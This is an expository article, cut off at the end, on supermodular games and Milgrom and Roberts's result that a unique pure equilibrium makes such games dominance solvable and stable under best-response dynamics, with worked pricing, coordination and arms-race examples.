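# Supermodular games: when best responses and learning lead to a unique equilibrium

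## What are supermodular games, best-response dynamics and dominance solvability?

In a supermodular game, each player gains more from raising her own strategy when the others raise theirs. Game theory uses "game" for any situation in which a participant's result depends on the choices of others as well as her own. Firms that set prices for competing goods often play a supermodular game, since a rise in one firm's price makes a rise in the other's more profitable. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, give bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology as other examples. A depositor has more reason to withdraw her money when other depositors withdraw theirs, and a communication system is often worth more to a newcomer when more people already use it.

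Players might arrive at an outcome by reacting to experience or by reasoning before they act. In best-response dynamics, players repeatedly switch to a best response to the others' latest strategies. Dominance solvability instead assumes that players reason in advance. They eliminate every strategy that does worse than some alternative no matter what the others do, and keep doing this in the smaller game that remains. The game is dominance solvable if a single outcome survives. In general, neither process is guaranteed to settle on one outcome, but Milgrom and Roberts proved that in a supermodular game with only one pure-strategy equilibrium, both lead to that equilibrium.

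### Two firms setting prices

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number to every strategy profile, which is a list with one strategy per player.

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical goods, and each names a price between 0 and 6. Demand for firm 1 is 12 − 2p₁ + p₂, so the firm loses two units of sales for each unit it adds to its own price and gains one for each unit its rival adds. (The ceiling of 6 keeps demand from turning negative.) Costs are zero. Firm 1's payoff is therefore its revenue,

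f₁(p₁, p₂) = p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂) = 12p₁ − 2p₁² + p₁p₂,

and firm 2's payoff has the same form with the subscripts exchanged.

A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's payoff against given strategies of the others. For firm 1, the derivative of profit with respect to its own price is 12 − 4p₁ + p₂, which is zero at p₁ = 3 + p₂/4. The best response therefore rises from 3, when the rival charges nothing, to 4.5, when the rival charges the maximum price. In other games a player may have several best responses to the same play by the others, and we then use the highest and lowest of them, which coincide in this example.

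In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a definite strategy, instead of randomizing over several, and that strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The two firms are in equilibrium when p₁ = 3 + p₂/4 and p₂ = 3 + p₁/4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives p₁ − p₂ = −(p₁ − p₂)/4, so the prices must be equal, and solving for the common price gives 4. At (4, 4) each firm sells 8 units and earns 32. An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. Here both firms would earn 36 at (6, 6), but that is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn 40.5 by cutting its price to 4.5 if the other stayed at 6.

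Under best-response dynamics, if both firms in this game start with prices of 0 and revise them at the same time, they move to 3, then 3.75, then 3.9375. Cournot used this kind of process in his 1838 study of oligopoly. Milgrom and Roberts object that it "attributes extreme foolishness to the players", because each firm goes on expecting its rival to repeat the last price even though the rival keeps changing it. This is one reason they looked for a result that also covers many other learning processes.

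### Striking out strategies

A strategy is strictly dominated ("strongly dominated" in Milgrom and Roberts) if the same player has another strategy that does better whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In the version in Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. A player who defects gets 6 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, and one round of elimination solves the game.

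The price game takes more rounds. A firm's profit rises with its own price up to the best response, which is never below 3, so a price of 3 earns more than any lower price whatever the rival charges. By the same reasoning, a price of 4.5 earns more than any higher price. Once both firms have eliminated prices below 3 and above 4.5, best responses lie between 3.75 and 4.125, and a second round eliminates all prices outside that range. The first round requires only that each firm be rational. The second also requires each firm to know that its rival is rational, and the third requires each firm to know that its rival knows the firm is rational.

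A strategy is serially undominated if it survives every finite round of elimination. Milgrom and Roberts eliminate a strategy only if a pure strategy dominates it. The usual definition of dominance solvability also allows a lottery over strategies to dominate, so it can eliminate more. Neither rule eliminates an equilibrium strategy, so if their rule leaves a single profile and that profile is an equilibrium, the usual rule leaves the same one.

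### A game with two equilibria

Suppose two firms must each choose between an old technical standard and a new one, and they earn something only if they choose the same one. In each cell, the first number is firm 1's payoff and the second is firm 2's.

| | Firm 2: old | Firm 2: new |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: old | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1: new | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The table shows the coordination game from *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026), which has payoffs γ and 1 − γ for the two ways of matching, with γ = 0.4 and every payoff multiplied by five. The game has two pure equilibria, (old, old) and (new, new). It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm independently picks the new standard with probability 2/5 and earns 1.2 on average.

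Neither standard is strictly dominated, so iterated elimination removes nothing. Best-response dynamics don't predict a single outcome either. If the firms start with different standards and revise simultaneously, they swap standards forever, and if they take turns, the outcome depends on which firm moves first.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently proposed rationalizability as an account of what reasoning can establish in such a game. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others' play, that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best responses to some belief, and so on without end. Firm 1 can choose the old standard because it expects firm 2 to do so, and can explain that expectation by supposing that firm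 2 expects the old standard from firm 1. The same reasoning supports the new standard, so firm 1 could choose old while firm 2 chooses new. Neither firm has made an error of logic, yet the result is not an equilibrium. Pearce points out this gap between rationalizability and Nash equilibrium.

Aumann's correlated equilibrium lets players coordinate using a random device that gives each of them a suggested strategy. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating when the others follow theirs. For example, the two firms could watch the same coin toss and both adopt the old standard on heads and the new one on tails, for an average payoff of 2.5 each. A firm that sees heads knows the other will choose the old standard, so it would lose by choosing the new one.

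The suggestions can also be private, which allows outcomes that no lottery among Nash equilibria can achieve. Aumann shows this with the game of chicken. If both players yield, each gets 6, and if both dare, each gets nothing. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 7 and the other gets 2. The device picks each of the three outcomes other than the double dare with probability 1/3 and tells each player only her own part. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so she expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, and prefers 7 to 6. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5, compared with 4⅔ in the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium. Chicken is a game of strategic substitutes, the opposite of complementarity, because a player's best response is to play less boldly when the other plays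 more boldly.

Players use only serially undominated strategies in any pure, mixed or correlated equilibrium, and every rationalizable strategy is also serially undominated. If elimination leaves one profile, all of these solution concepts give the same prediction, so the theorist doesn't have to choose among them.

### Order, join and meet

"Raising" a strategy only makes sense if strategies are ordered. A partial order is a relation ≥ that is reflexive (x ≥ x), transitive (x ≥ y and y ≥ z imply x ≥ z) and antisymmetric (x ≥ y and y ≥ x imply x = y). It may leave some pairs unranked. Vectors are usually compared component by component, so the price pair (3, 5) is above (2, 4), but (2, 5) and (3, 4) are unranked.

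The join of two points, x ∨ y, is the smallest point at or above both, and their meet, x ∧ y, is the largest point at or below both. For (2, 5) and (3, 4), taking the larger number in each place gives the join, (3, 5), and taking the smaller gives the meet, (2, 4). A lattice is a set that contains the join and meet of every two of its points. A complete lattice contains a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound for every subset, finite or infinite.

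The interval [0, 6] is a complete lattice, and so is the square of all price pairs from the game above. The open interval (0, 1) is a lattice but not a complete one, since no point in it lies above all the others. The set of pairs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 is not a lattice, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but no point above both. A player who divides a fixed budget between two activities has a strategy set of this shape, so the theory does not apply to her under the ordinary order, even if the activities complement each other.

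### Complementarity, within a strategy and between players

A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for all x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y).

Rearranging the inequality gives f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y), so the step from the meet up to x adds no more than the same step taken from y. For example, let x₁ be a firm's machinery, x₂ the training of its staff, and f(x) = x₁x₂ its output. One unit of either alone produces nothing and one unit of each produces 1, so the original inequality for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0 + 0 ≤ 0 + 1. When a strategy is a single number, the condition always holds, because the smaller of any two numbers is their meet and the larger is their join.

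Increasing differences apply the same idea across players. A payoff f(x, y), where x is the player's own strategy and y the strategies of the others, has increasing differences if for every x ≥ x′ the gain f(x, y) − f(x′, y) never falls as y rises. In the price game, raising one's own price from 3 to 4 changes profit by p₂ − 2, which is a loss of 2 when the rival charges nothing and a gain of 4 when the rival charges 6. In the coordination game, with "new" as the higher strategy, switching from old to new changes a firm's payoff by −2 if the other firm stays with the old standard and by +3 if the other has switched. For finite two-player games, it is enough to compare neighbouring actions. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) states the condition this way, but with a strict inequality where Milgrom and Roberts allow equality.

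For smooth payoffs there is a quicker test, which Milgrom and Roberts credit to Donald Topkis. A twice continuously differentiable function on an interval of n-dimensional space is supermodular if and only if ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of different variables. To see why, take two variables x and y, raise x by h, and ask how much more this adds after y has risen by k:

[f(x + h, y + k) − f(x, y + k)] − [f(x + h, y) − f(x, y)].

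This difference of differences equals the integral of the cross-partial ∂²f/∂x∂y over the rectangle with sides h and k. If the cross-partial is nonnegative everywhere, so is the integral. If it is negative at some point, then by continuity it is negative on a small rectangle around that point, and the inequality fails there. In the price game, the cross-partial ∂²f₁/∂p₁∂p₂ is 1 everywhere, so the expression equals hk and the game satisfies the inequality.

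The test puts no condition on the payoff's second derivative with respect to any single variable. In the price game, the second derivative in a firm's own price is −4, but this doesn't matter because any term that depends only on one's own strategy cancels out of the difference of differences. In Milgrom and Roberts's model of an arms race, a country with arms x₁ facing an opponent with x₂ receives B(x₁ − x₂) − C(x₁), where B is a smooth concave benefit from superiority and C is the cost. The cross-partial is −B″(x₁ − x₂), which is nonnegative because B is concave. It doesn't depend on C, so C can have any smooth shape. Textbook proofs that an equilibrium exists usually assume that payoffs are quasiconcave in a player's own strategy, which for a single number means that they never fall and then rise again. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, proved existence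 without that assumption.

### The four conditions

Each player i chooses a strategy xᵢ from her strategy set Sᵢ and receives a payoff fᵢ, and x₋ᵢ denotes the other players' strategies. Milgrom and Roberts call a game supermodular if four conditions hold for every player i.

- A1. Sᵢ is a complete lattice.
- A2. fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is order continuous in x₋ᵢ for fixed xᵢ, is order upper semicontinuous in xᵢ for fixed x₋ᵢ, and has a finite upper bound.
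- A3. fᵢ is supermodular in her own strategy: fᵢ(x, x₋ᵢ) + fᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) ≤ fᵢ(x ∧ y, x₋ᵢ) + fᵢ(x ∨ y, x₋ᵢ) for all x and y in Sᵢ.
- A4. fᵢ has increasing differences: if xᵢ ≥ xᵢ′ and x₋ᵢ ≥ x₋ᵢ′, then fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) ≥ fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ′) − fᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ′).

The continuity conditions in A2 are defined using chains, which are sets of points in which any two can be ranked. A function is order continuous if, along every rising or falling chain, it converges to its value at the chain's limit. Upper semicontinuity is weaker because it allows the value at the limit to jump above the values that lead up to it, but not to drop below them.

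The price game meets all four conditions. Its strategy sets are closed intervals, its payoffs are polynomials on a bounded square, each strategy is a single number, and the cross-partial is 1. The coordination game meets them too. A1 to A3 hold automatically when each player has two ranked strategies, and A4 holds because −2 is less than +3. In a game with finitely many players, if each strategy set is an interval (in one or more dimensions) and payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, it is enough that no cross-partial of fᵢ is negative, either between two components of player i's own strategy or between one of her components and one of another player's.

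Real firms may fit the conditions only in part. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, call price competition between differentiated goods a classic example but warn that not every such game is supermodular. They also cite a 2019 study of Belgian manufacturing by Amiti and colleagues, which found strong complementarities in pricing among large firms but none among small ones.

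### Where the theory came from

Topkis introduced this class in 1979 under the name submodular games, after earlier work on optimization over lattices. He showed that in continuous games whose strategies lie in closed, bounded intervals, the highest and lowest best responses never fall when the others' strategies rise. A pure equilibrium therefore exists, and he showed that there is a largest and a smallest one and gave an algorithm for finding both. His examples included price competition with substitute goods and linear demand. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the term "strategic complements" in a 1985 study of oligopoly. Xavier Vives brought the lattice methods into economics in a 1985 working paper and a 1990 article, which shows that the set of equilibria is never empty and has its own order structure. Also in 1990, Milgrom and Roberts slightly weakened the definition of the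 class, extended the analysis from pure equilibria to mixed equilibria, correlated equilibria and rationalizable strategies, and added a general theory of learning for these games.

That extension answered a doubt that others had already raised about Nash equilibrium itself. Even when the equilibrium is unique, player 1 has reason to play her part only if she expects player 2 to play his, and he has reason to play his only if he expects her to play hers. Aumann concedes that this may sound like "a plain old circular argument". In an example from Bernheim, each player has four strategies, and in the only Nash equilibrium both choose their second and receive 3 each. But their first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because a cycle of conjectures supports them, and players who used only those two and outguessed each other equally often would average 3.5. So a unique equilibrium is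 not enough, in general, to determine what rational players should do. When is it enough for reasoning and learning to lead players to that equilibrium?

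## Why does a unique equilibrium make a supermodular game dominance solvable?

If a supermodular game has only one pure equilibrium, players can find it by repeatedly ruling out strictly dominated strategies. When the other players raise their strategies, a player's highest and lowest best responses never fall. Milgrom and Roberts used this to show that the highest strategies to survive elimination form an equilibrium, as do the lowest. If there is only one pure equilibrium, the highest and lowest survivors must be the same, so each player has only one strategy left.

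### Why best responses rise

Topkis's monotonicity theorem is about a single player who chooses x to maximize f(x, y), where y is the other players' strategies. Suppose f is supermodular in x and has increasing differences. Let y ≥ y′, let x be any best response to y, and let x′ be any best response to y′. Then the join x ∨ x′ is also a best response to y, and the meet x ∧ x′ is also a best response to y′.

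The proof is a chain of inequalities that begins and ends with zero:

0 ≤ f(x′, y′) − f(x ∧ x′, y′) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, y′) − f(x, y′) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, y) − f(x, y) ≤ 0.

The chain starts at or above zero because x′ is optimal against y′, so moving up from the meet to x′ can't lower the payoff. By supermodularity, that step adds no more than the step from x up to the join. By increasing differences, the step from x to the join adds at least as much against y as against y′. But x is optimal against y, so the step can't raise the payoff there. Every term in the chain must therefore equal zero. This means the meet is also optimal against y′ and the join is also optimal against y, which proves the theorem.

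The chain also runs in reverse, starting from the optimality of x. Flores-Hernández and Montes-de-Oca use this reverse version in *Noncooperative Games with Noncompact Joint Strategies Sets* (2011) for a player whose set of available strategies widens as the others' strategies rise.

When y = y′, the theorem shows that the join and meet of any two best responses are also best responses. A player with finitely many strategies therefore has a highest best response, which is the join of all her best responses, and a lowest one, which is their meet. Milgrom and Roberts prove that condition A2 guarantees a highest and a lowest best response when there are infinitely many strategies.

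Let x and x′ be the highest best responses to y and y′. Their join is a best response to y, so it can't be higher than x, which means x′ ≤ x. If x and x′ are instead the lowest best responses, their meet is a best response to y′. So x′ is at or below the meet, and hence x′ ≤ x.

A player with several best responses might still lower her strategy when the others raise theirs. If she is indifferent between 1 and 2 whatever the others do, she can choose 2 against low strategies and 1 against high ones. The theorem ranks whole sets of best responses, using the strong set order. A set A is above a set B if, for every a in A and b in B, the join of a and b belongs to A and their meet belongs to B. Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodularity*, gives the example of {1, 2, 3, 4}, which is above {0, 1, 2, 3} but not above {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5}, because the join of 1 and 2.5 is the larger number, 2.5, which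 is not in the first set.

Vives and Vravosinos note that every selection of best responses rises if the game is strictly supermodular. For smooth payoffs, strict supermodularity means that the cross-partials between different players' strategies are strictly positive. To see why selections rise, suppose y is strictly above y′ but x′ is not at or below x. Then the join of x and x′ is strictly above x, so the inequality from increasing differences is strict and the chain reduces to 0 < 0, a contradiction.

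### The largest and smallest equilibria

To apply this to a whole game, let H(x) be the profile in which each player uses her highest best response to the others' strategies in x, and let L(x) be the profile in which each uses her lowest. Both functions are nondecreasing by Topkis's theorem. If H(x) = x or L(x) = x, then x is a pure equilibrium, because every player is already using a best response.

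Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that any nondecreasing function F from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, a point x where F(x) = x. The proof uses the set of points x where F(x) ≥ x, which includes the bottom of the lattice. Let u be the least upper bound of this set.

For each such point x, we have x ≤ u and therefore x ≤ F(x) ≤ F(u). So F(u) is also an upper bound, and since u is the least one, u ≤ F(u). Applying F to both sides gives F(u) ≤ F(F(u)). F(u) is therefore in the collection, so F(u) ≤ u, and hence F(u) = u.

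Every fixed point belongs to the collection, so u is the largest fixed point. Reversing the order shows that the smallest fixed point is the greatest lower bound of the points with F(x) ≤ x.

The largest fixed point u of H is the largest pure equilibrium of the game. In any pure equilibrium x, each player uses a best response, which is at or below her highest one, so H(x) ≥ x and x is at or below u. Similarly, the smallest fixed point of L is the smallest pure equilibrium. In the price game, the points with H(p) ≥ p are those with p₁ ≤ 3 + p₂/4 and p₂ ≤ 3 + p₁/4. Combining the two gives p₁ ≤ 3.75 + p₁/16, so p₁ ≤ 4, and by symmetry p₂ ≤ 4. The least upper bound of these points is (4, 4).

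Tarski's theorem requires the lattice to be complete, but the function need not be continuous. On the open interval (0, 1), which is not complete, the function F(x) = (x + 1)/2 is increasing and has no fixed point. Tarski credits Anne C. Davis with showing that every incomplete lattice has some increasing function with no fixed point.

Yu (2024), in *Generalization of Zhou Fixed Point Theorem*, recounts that Topkis's 1979 result on the largest and smallest equilibria rests on Tarski's theorem. Topkis's paper also contains two algorithms for finding an equilibrium. In round-robin optimization, players take turns choosing a best response while the others' strategies stay fixed. In simultaneous optimization, all players revise at once. If the players start from the lowest profile, the first revision can't lower any strategy. Later revisions don't either, because best responses rise with the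 other players' strategies. In the price game, firms that start at 0 and take turns charge 3 and 3.75 after one move each, and about 3.94 and 3.98 after two.

A supermodular game may also have equilibria between the largest and the smallest. Vives found cases in which the equilibria form a complete lattice, and Zhou proved that they always do in *The set of Nash equilibria of a supermodular game* (1994). To do so, he extended Tarski's theorem from functions to correspondences, which can assign several best responses to the same strategy profile.

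Zhou's lattice property guarantees that any two equilibria have a smallest equilibrium above both, but their join may not be an equilibrium. Suppose that three players each choose 0 or 1. Players 1 and 2 always receive 0, and player 3 receives x₃(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), so she wants to choose 1 only if both of the others do. Both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equilibria. Their join, (1, 1, 0), is not, because player 3 would gain 0.5 by switching to 1. The smallest equilibrium above both is (1, 1, 1).

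In *Existence and Structure of Nash Equilibria for Supermodular Games*, Yu (2024) shows by counterexample that Zhou's proof relied on a false statement about which subsets of a complete lattice are topologically closed. Yu repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds. In the paper on fixed points, Yu also derives the lattice property from the order-based form of continuity that Milgrom and Roberts use.

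### What one round of elimination removes

To determine whether players can rule out strategies that belong to no equilibrium, Milgrom and Roberts prove a lemma about a single round of elimination. Suppose a player knows that the others' strategies lie in some interval. She can then eliminate every strategy that does not lie between her lowest best response to the bottom of the interval and her highest best response to the top, inclusive.

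To prove the upper half, let t be the others' strategies at the top of the interval, let h be player i's highest best response to t, and let z be a strategy that is not at or below h. The claim is that the meet h ∧ z strictly dominates z. If y is any combination of the others' strategies in the interval, then

fᵢ(z, y) − fᵢ(h ∧ z, y) ≤ fᵢ(z, t) − fᵢ(h ∧ z, t) ≤ fᵢ(h ∨ z, t) − fᵢ(h, t) < 0.

The first inequality follows from A4, increasing differences. Since z is above the meet and t is at or above y, moving from the meet up to z is worth at least as much against t as against y. The next inequality follows from A3, supermodularity in the player's own strategy. Against t, moving from the meet up to z is worth no more than moving from h up to the join. The final inequality is strict because z is not at or below h, so the join is strictly above h. Since h is the highest best response to t, the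 join must do worse than h against t. So z does worse than the meet against everything the others might still do. The lower half of the lemma has the same proof with the order reversed, with z dominated by its join with the lowest best response.

When a strategy is a single number, A3 adds no restriction. If z is greater than h, their meet is h and their join is z, so the two sides of the middle inequality are identical. In the price game, the highest best response to a rival who may charge anything up to 6 is 4.5. Raising the price from 4.5 to 5 changes the firm's profit by −3.5 + p₂/2. This change is most favourable at p₂ = 6, where the firm still loses 0.5.

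When strategies have several components, the lemma has to use the meet because the best response itself may not dominate the strategy being eliminated. Suppose a firm chooses machinery x₁ and training x₂, each between 0 and 3, and its payoff is −(x₁ − y)² − (x₂ − 2)², where y is a rival's machinery and lies between 0 and 2. The best response to y = 2 is h = (2, 2). The strategy z = (1, 3) is not at or below h, but h does not dominate it, because against y = 0, h earns −4 and z earns −2. The meet of h and z is (1, 2), which has the same machinery as z and less training. It earns exactly 1 more than z whatever the rival does.

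The interval in the lemma can't be narrower, because its endpoints are best responses to strategies the others might still play, and no strategy can dominate a best response. Milgrom and Roberts also allow a strategy to be dominated by any strategy in the player's original set, including one removed in an earlier round. This makes no difference in the price game, because the dominating price is always an endpoint of the new interval.

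### Closing in from both ends

Milgrom and Roberts's main theorem follows from applying the lemma repeatedly. Let a₀ be the lowest strategy profile in the game and b₀ the highest. Each player's opponents play between a₀ and b₀, so the first round of elimination leaves only profiles between a₁ = L(a₀) and b₁ = H(b₀). The second leaves only profiles between a₂ = L(a₁) and b₂ = H(b₁), and so on. The surviving strategies may not fill the whole interval, but a strategy that can be eliminated when opponents may play anything in the interval can also be eliminated when they have fewer options.

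The upper bounds never rise. Since b₀ is the highest profile, b₁ ≤ b₀, and since H is nondecreasing, b₂ = H(b₁) ≤ H(b₀) = b₁. The same argument applies at every later round, and a symmetric argument shows that the lower bounds never fall. If the strategy sets are finite, both sequences stop changing after finitely many rounds. The upper one stops at a profile b with H(b) = b and the lower one at a profile a with L(a) = a, so both a and b are equilibria. If the strategy sets are infinite, the bounds may never stop changing, but they still have limits because the lattice is complete, and condition A2 ensures that these limits are equilibria.

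No round removes an equilibrium strategy, because it is a best response to the other players' equilibrium strategies, which also remain. The two limits therefore survive every round. This gives Milgrom and Roberts's theorem that every player has a largest and a smallest serially undominated strategy, and that the players' largest such strategies form a pure Nash equilibrium, as do their smallest.

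In the price game, the best response to a price p is 3 + p/4, so each round replaces each end of the interval with the best response to it.

| Rounds completed | Lowest surviving price | Highest surviving price | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.125 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3.9375 | 4.03125 | 0.09375 |

Each round divides the width of the range of surviving prices by four, because a best response changes by a quarter of the change in the rival's price. After k rounds, the surviving prices run from 4 − 4/4ᵏ to 4 + 2/4ᵏ. Every price other than 4 drops out in some round, but no finite number of rounds removes them all. For example, a price of 3.99 survives four rounds and drops out in the fifth.

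### What uniqueness adds

The largest and smallest serially undominated profiles in a supermodular game are both pure equilibria. If the game has only one pure equilibrium, these profiles are the same, so each player has exactly one strategy left and the game is dominance solvable. We can therefore determine whether a supermodular game is dominance solvable by counting its pure equilibria, without carrying out the elimination.

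A symmetric supermodular game is dominance solvable if it has only one symmetric equilibrium. The players in such a game are interchangeable, so elimination leaves them all with the same largest strategy and the same smallest one. Both bounds are therefore symmetric equilibria. If there is only one symmetric equilibrium, the bounds coincide, and there can't be any asymmetric equilibria either.

In the arms race, a country's payoff is B(x₁ − x₂) − C(x₁). If both countries choose the same level x, strictly between the lowest and highest available, this is an equilibrium only if C′(x) = B′(0), because otherwise either country could gain from a small change. When the marginal cost of arms rises with x, at most one level satisfies this equation. If that level is the only symmetric equilibrium, the game is dominance solvable, so there is no need to check for equilibria in which one country has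 more arms than the other.

Milgrom and Roberts extend the example to a race over infinitely many periods, in which a strategy is a whole path of arms stocks. That game also has only one symmetric pure equilibrium. Each round of elimination leaves a band of paths around this equilibrium, and a path that leaves the band does worse than the same path with every stock outside the band moved to the nearest edge.

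Vives and Vravosinos report that if a symmetric game is strictly supermodular and each strategy is a single number, every equilibrium is symmetric. With two players, suppose that player 1's strategy x₁ were greater than player 2's strategy x₂ in equilibrium. Player 2 would then face a higher opposing strategy than player 1 does, so her best response could not be lower than his, which contradicts x₁ > x₂.

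Under the usual definition, a lottery over strategies can also dominate a strategy. This can't move the two bounds, because both are equilibria, but it can eliminate more strategies between them. Suppose two players each choose 0, 1 or 2, and each receives the payoff in the row for her own choice and the column for the other player's.

| Own choice | Other chooses 0 | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
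|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The gain from each step up rises from left to right, so the game is supermodular. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose 0, or for both to choose 2. No pure strategy dominates 1, because 0 does worse against 2 and 2 does worse against 0. But tossing a fair coin between 0 and 2 gives an expected payoff of 2 whatever the other player does, which is always better than playing 1. The usual rule therefore eliminates 1, while the rule in Milgrom and Roberts's proof keeps it. Under both rules, the largest surviving strategy is 2 and the smallest is 0. When the largest and smallest survivors are equal, both rules leave only that strategy.

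The same bounds apply to mixed equilibria, correlated equilibria and rationalizable play, since all of these use only serially undominated strategies. The largest and smallest pure equilibria are also instances of each concept, so none has tighter bounds than the others. A device that sends private suggestions therefore doesn't help the firms in the price game, as it does the players in chicken, because the only suggestions both firms would follow are to charge 4.

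Reaching this conclusion through elimination avoids a difficulty with mixed strategies. Tarski's theorem can't be applied to them directly because, when strategies have several components, lotteries over them generally don't form a lattice under the usual order, stochastic dominance. One lottery is above another in this order if it gives at least as high an average for every nondecreasing function of the outcome. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) illustrates the problem with two lotteries. One picks (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and the other picks (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. An even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 0) is below both, and so is an even chance of (0, 0) or (0, 1), but there is no greatest lottery below both.

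The elimination argument doesn't need to rank lotteries because it only restricts which pure strategies a lottery can include. Che and colleagues handled the problem differently, by proving a fixed-point theorem for ordered sets in which two points may have several minimal upper bounds and several maximal lower bounds. They used it to show that mixed equilibria lie between the largest and smallest pure equilibria even when payoffs are discontinuous.

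### A unique equilibrium that elimination cannot find

Without complementarity, a game can have a unique equilibrium and no dominated strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to her if they differ. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each player showing heads half the time. Each strategy is the best response to one of the opponent's strategies, so neither player has a dominated strategy to eliminate.

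In matching pennies, both strategies are rationalizable for both players. Player 1 can show heads because he expects heads from player 2. She might show heads because she expects tails from him, and he might show tails because he expects tails from her. She might show tails because she expects heads from him, which completes the cycle. Such a cycle can continue forever without reaching an equilibrium. In a supermodular game, players can also justify strategies that belong to no equilibrium, but only if the game has more than one pure equilibrium. The highest surviving strategies are best responses to one another, so each player can justify playing his by expecting the others to play theirs.

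Matching pennies isn't supermodular under any order of the strategies, because every supermodular game has a pure equilibrium and matching pennies has none. If heads is the higher strategy for both players, switching from tails to heads changes player 1's payoff by −2 when player 2 shows tails and by +2 when she shows heads, so player 1's payoffs have increasing differences. Player 2's payoffs don't, because her gain from the same switch falls from +2 to −2 as player 1 moves from tails to heads. Reversing the order of one player's strategies gives player 2's payoffs increasing differences, but player 1's payoffs no longer have them.

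In general, a game with a unique pure equilibrium need not be dominance solvable. Bernheim's game, in which each player has four strategies, is a counterexample. By the theorem, no ordering of those strategies makes his game supermodular.

### When the two bounds differ

If a supermodular game has several pure equilibria, elimination removes every strategy outside the range between the smallest and largest equilibria, but it doesn't select among them. It may remove nothing, as in the coordination game with two technical standards, where the equilibria are the lowest and highest profiles. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their result "is of little help" in such cases.

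A version of their search model falls between these extremes. Two traders each choose an effort between 0 and 4 to find a partner. A trader who makes effort x while the other makes effort y receives αxy − x³/3, where α measures how easily traders meet. When α = 1, the best response to y is √y, and the pure equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Elimination lowers the upper bound on effort from 4 to 2, then to about 1.41, then to about 1.19, and so on towards 1. The lower bound stays at 0, because a trader who expects no effort from the other makes none.

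Every effort from 0 to 1 survives, since each is a best response to some effort in that range. A trader could choose 0.5 because she expects 0.25, even though neither number belongs to a pure equilibrium. The theorem therefore rules out efforts above 1 but doesn't determine whether the market will be active.

The bounds are still useful for predicting how behaviour changes with the environment. Milgrom and Roberts show that if a parameter change doesn't reduce any player's gain from a higher strategy, neither the largest nor the smallest equilibrium can fall. This follows from Tarski's formula because the change raises H, so every profile that satisfied H(x) ≥ x still does, and the least upper bound of such profiles can't fall. Raising α from 1 to 1.5 in the search model raises the largest equilibrium effort from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the smallest at 0. In the price game, where the bounds coincide,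 a cost of 1 per unit for firm 1 raises its equilibrium price from 4 to about 4.53. The rival's price rises to about 4.13 even though its own costs haven't changed.

Milgrom and Roberts also show that if each player benefits, or at least doesn't lose, when the others raise their strategies, then everyone does at least as well in a higher equilibrium as in a lower one. When the others move from the lower equilibrium to the higher one, a player gains or at least doesn't lose before she changes anything. Moving to her own strategy in the higher equilibrium can't then make her worse off, because it is a best response to theirs. In the search model with α = 1, each trader gets 2/3 at (1, 1) and nothing at (0, 0). Each would get 4/3 if both chose an effort of 2, but elimination removes that effort in its second round.

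## How do best-response dynamics reach the unique equilibrium?

Best-response dynamics converge to a unique equilibrium because the bounds that tighten during the elimination of dominated strategies also limit actual play. If all players' strategies lie between two bounds, any best response to them lies between the next, tighter pair. When the game has only one pure equilibrium, the bounds converge to it, and so does play, even if the players don't reason about one another.

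### Who revises, and when

In simultaneous best-response dynamics, all players revise in every round, while in one-at-a-time dynamics, a single player revises at each step. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) also requires that this player not already be best responding, so play stops only at an equilibrium. Asynchronous dynamics let any group of players revise at each step, so they include both versions as special cases. Neary lists three common rules for choosing the group: draw one player at random, let each player move with the same fixed probability, or let everyone move.

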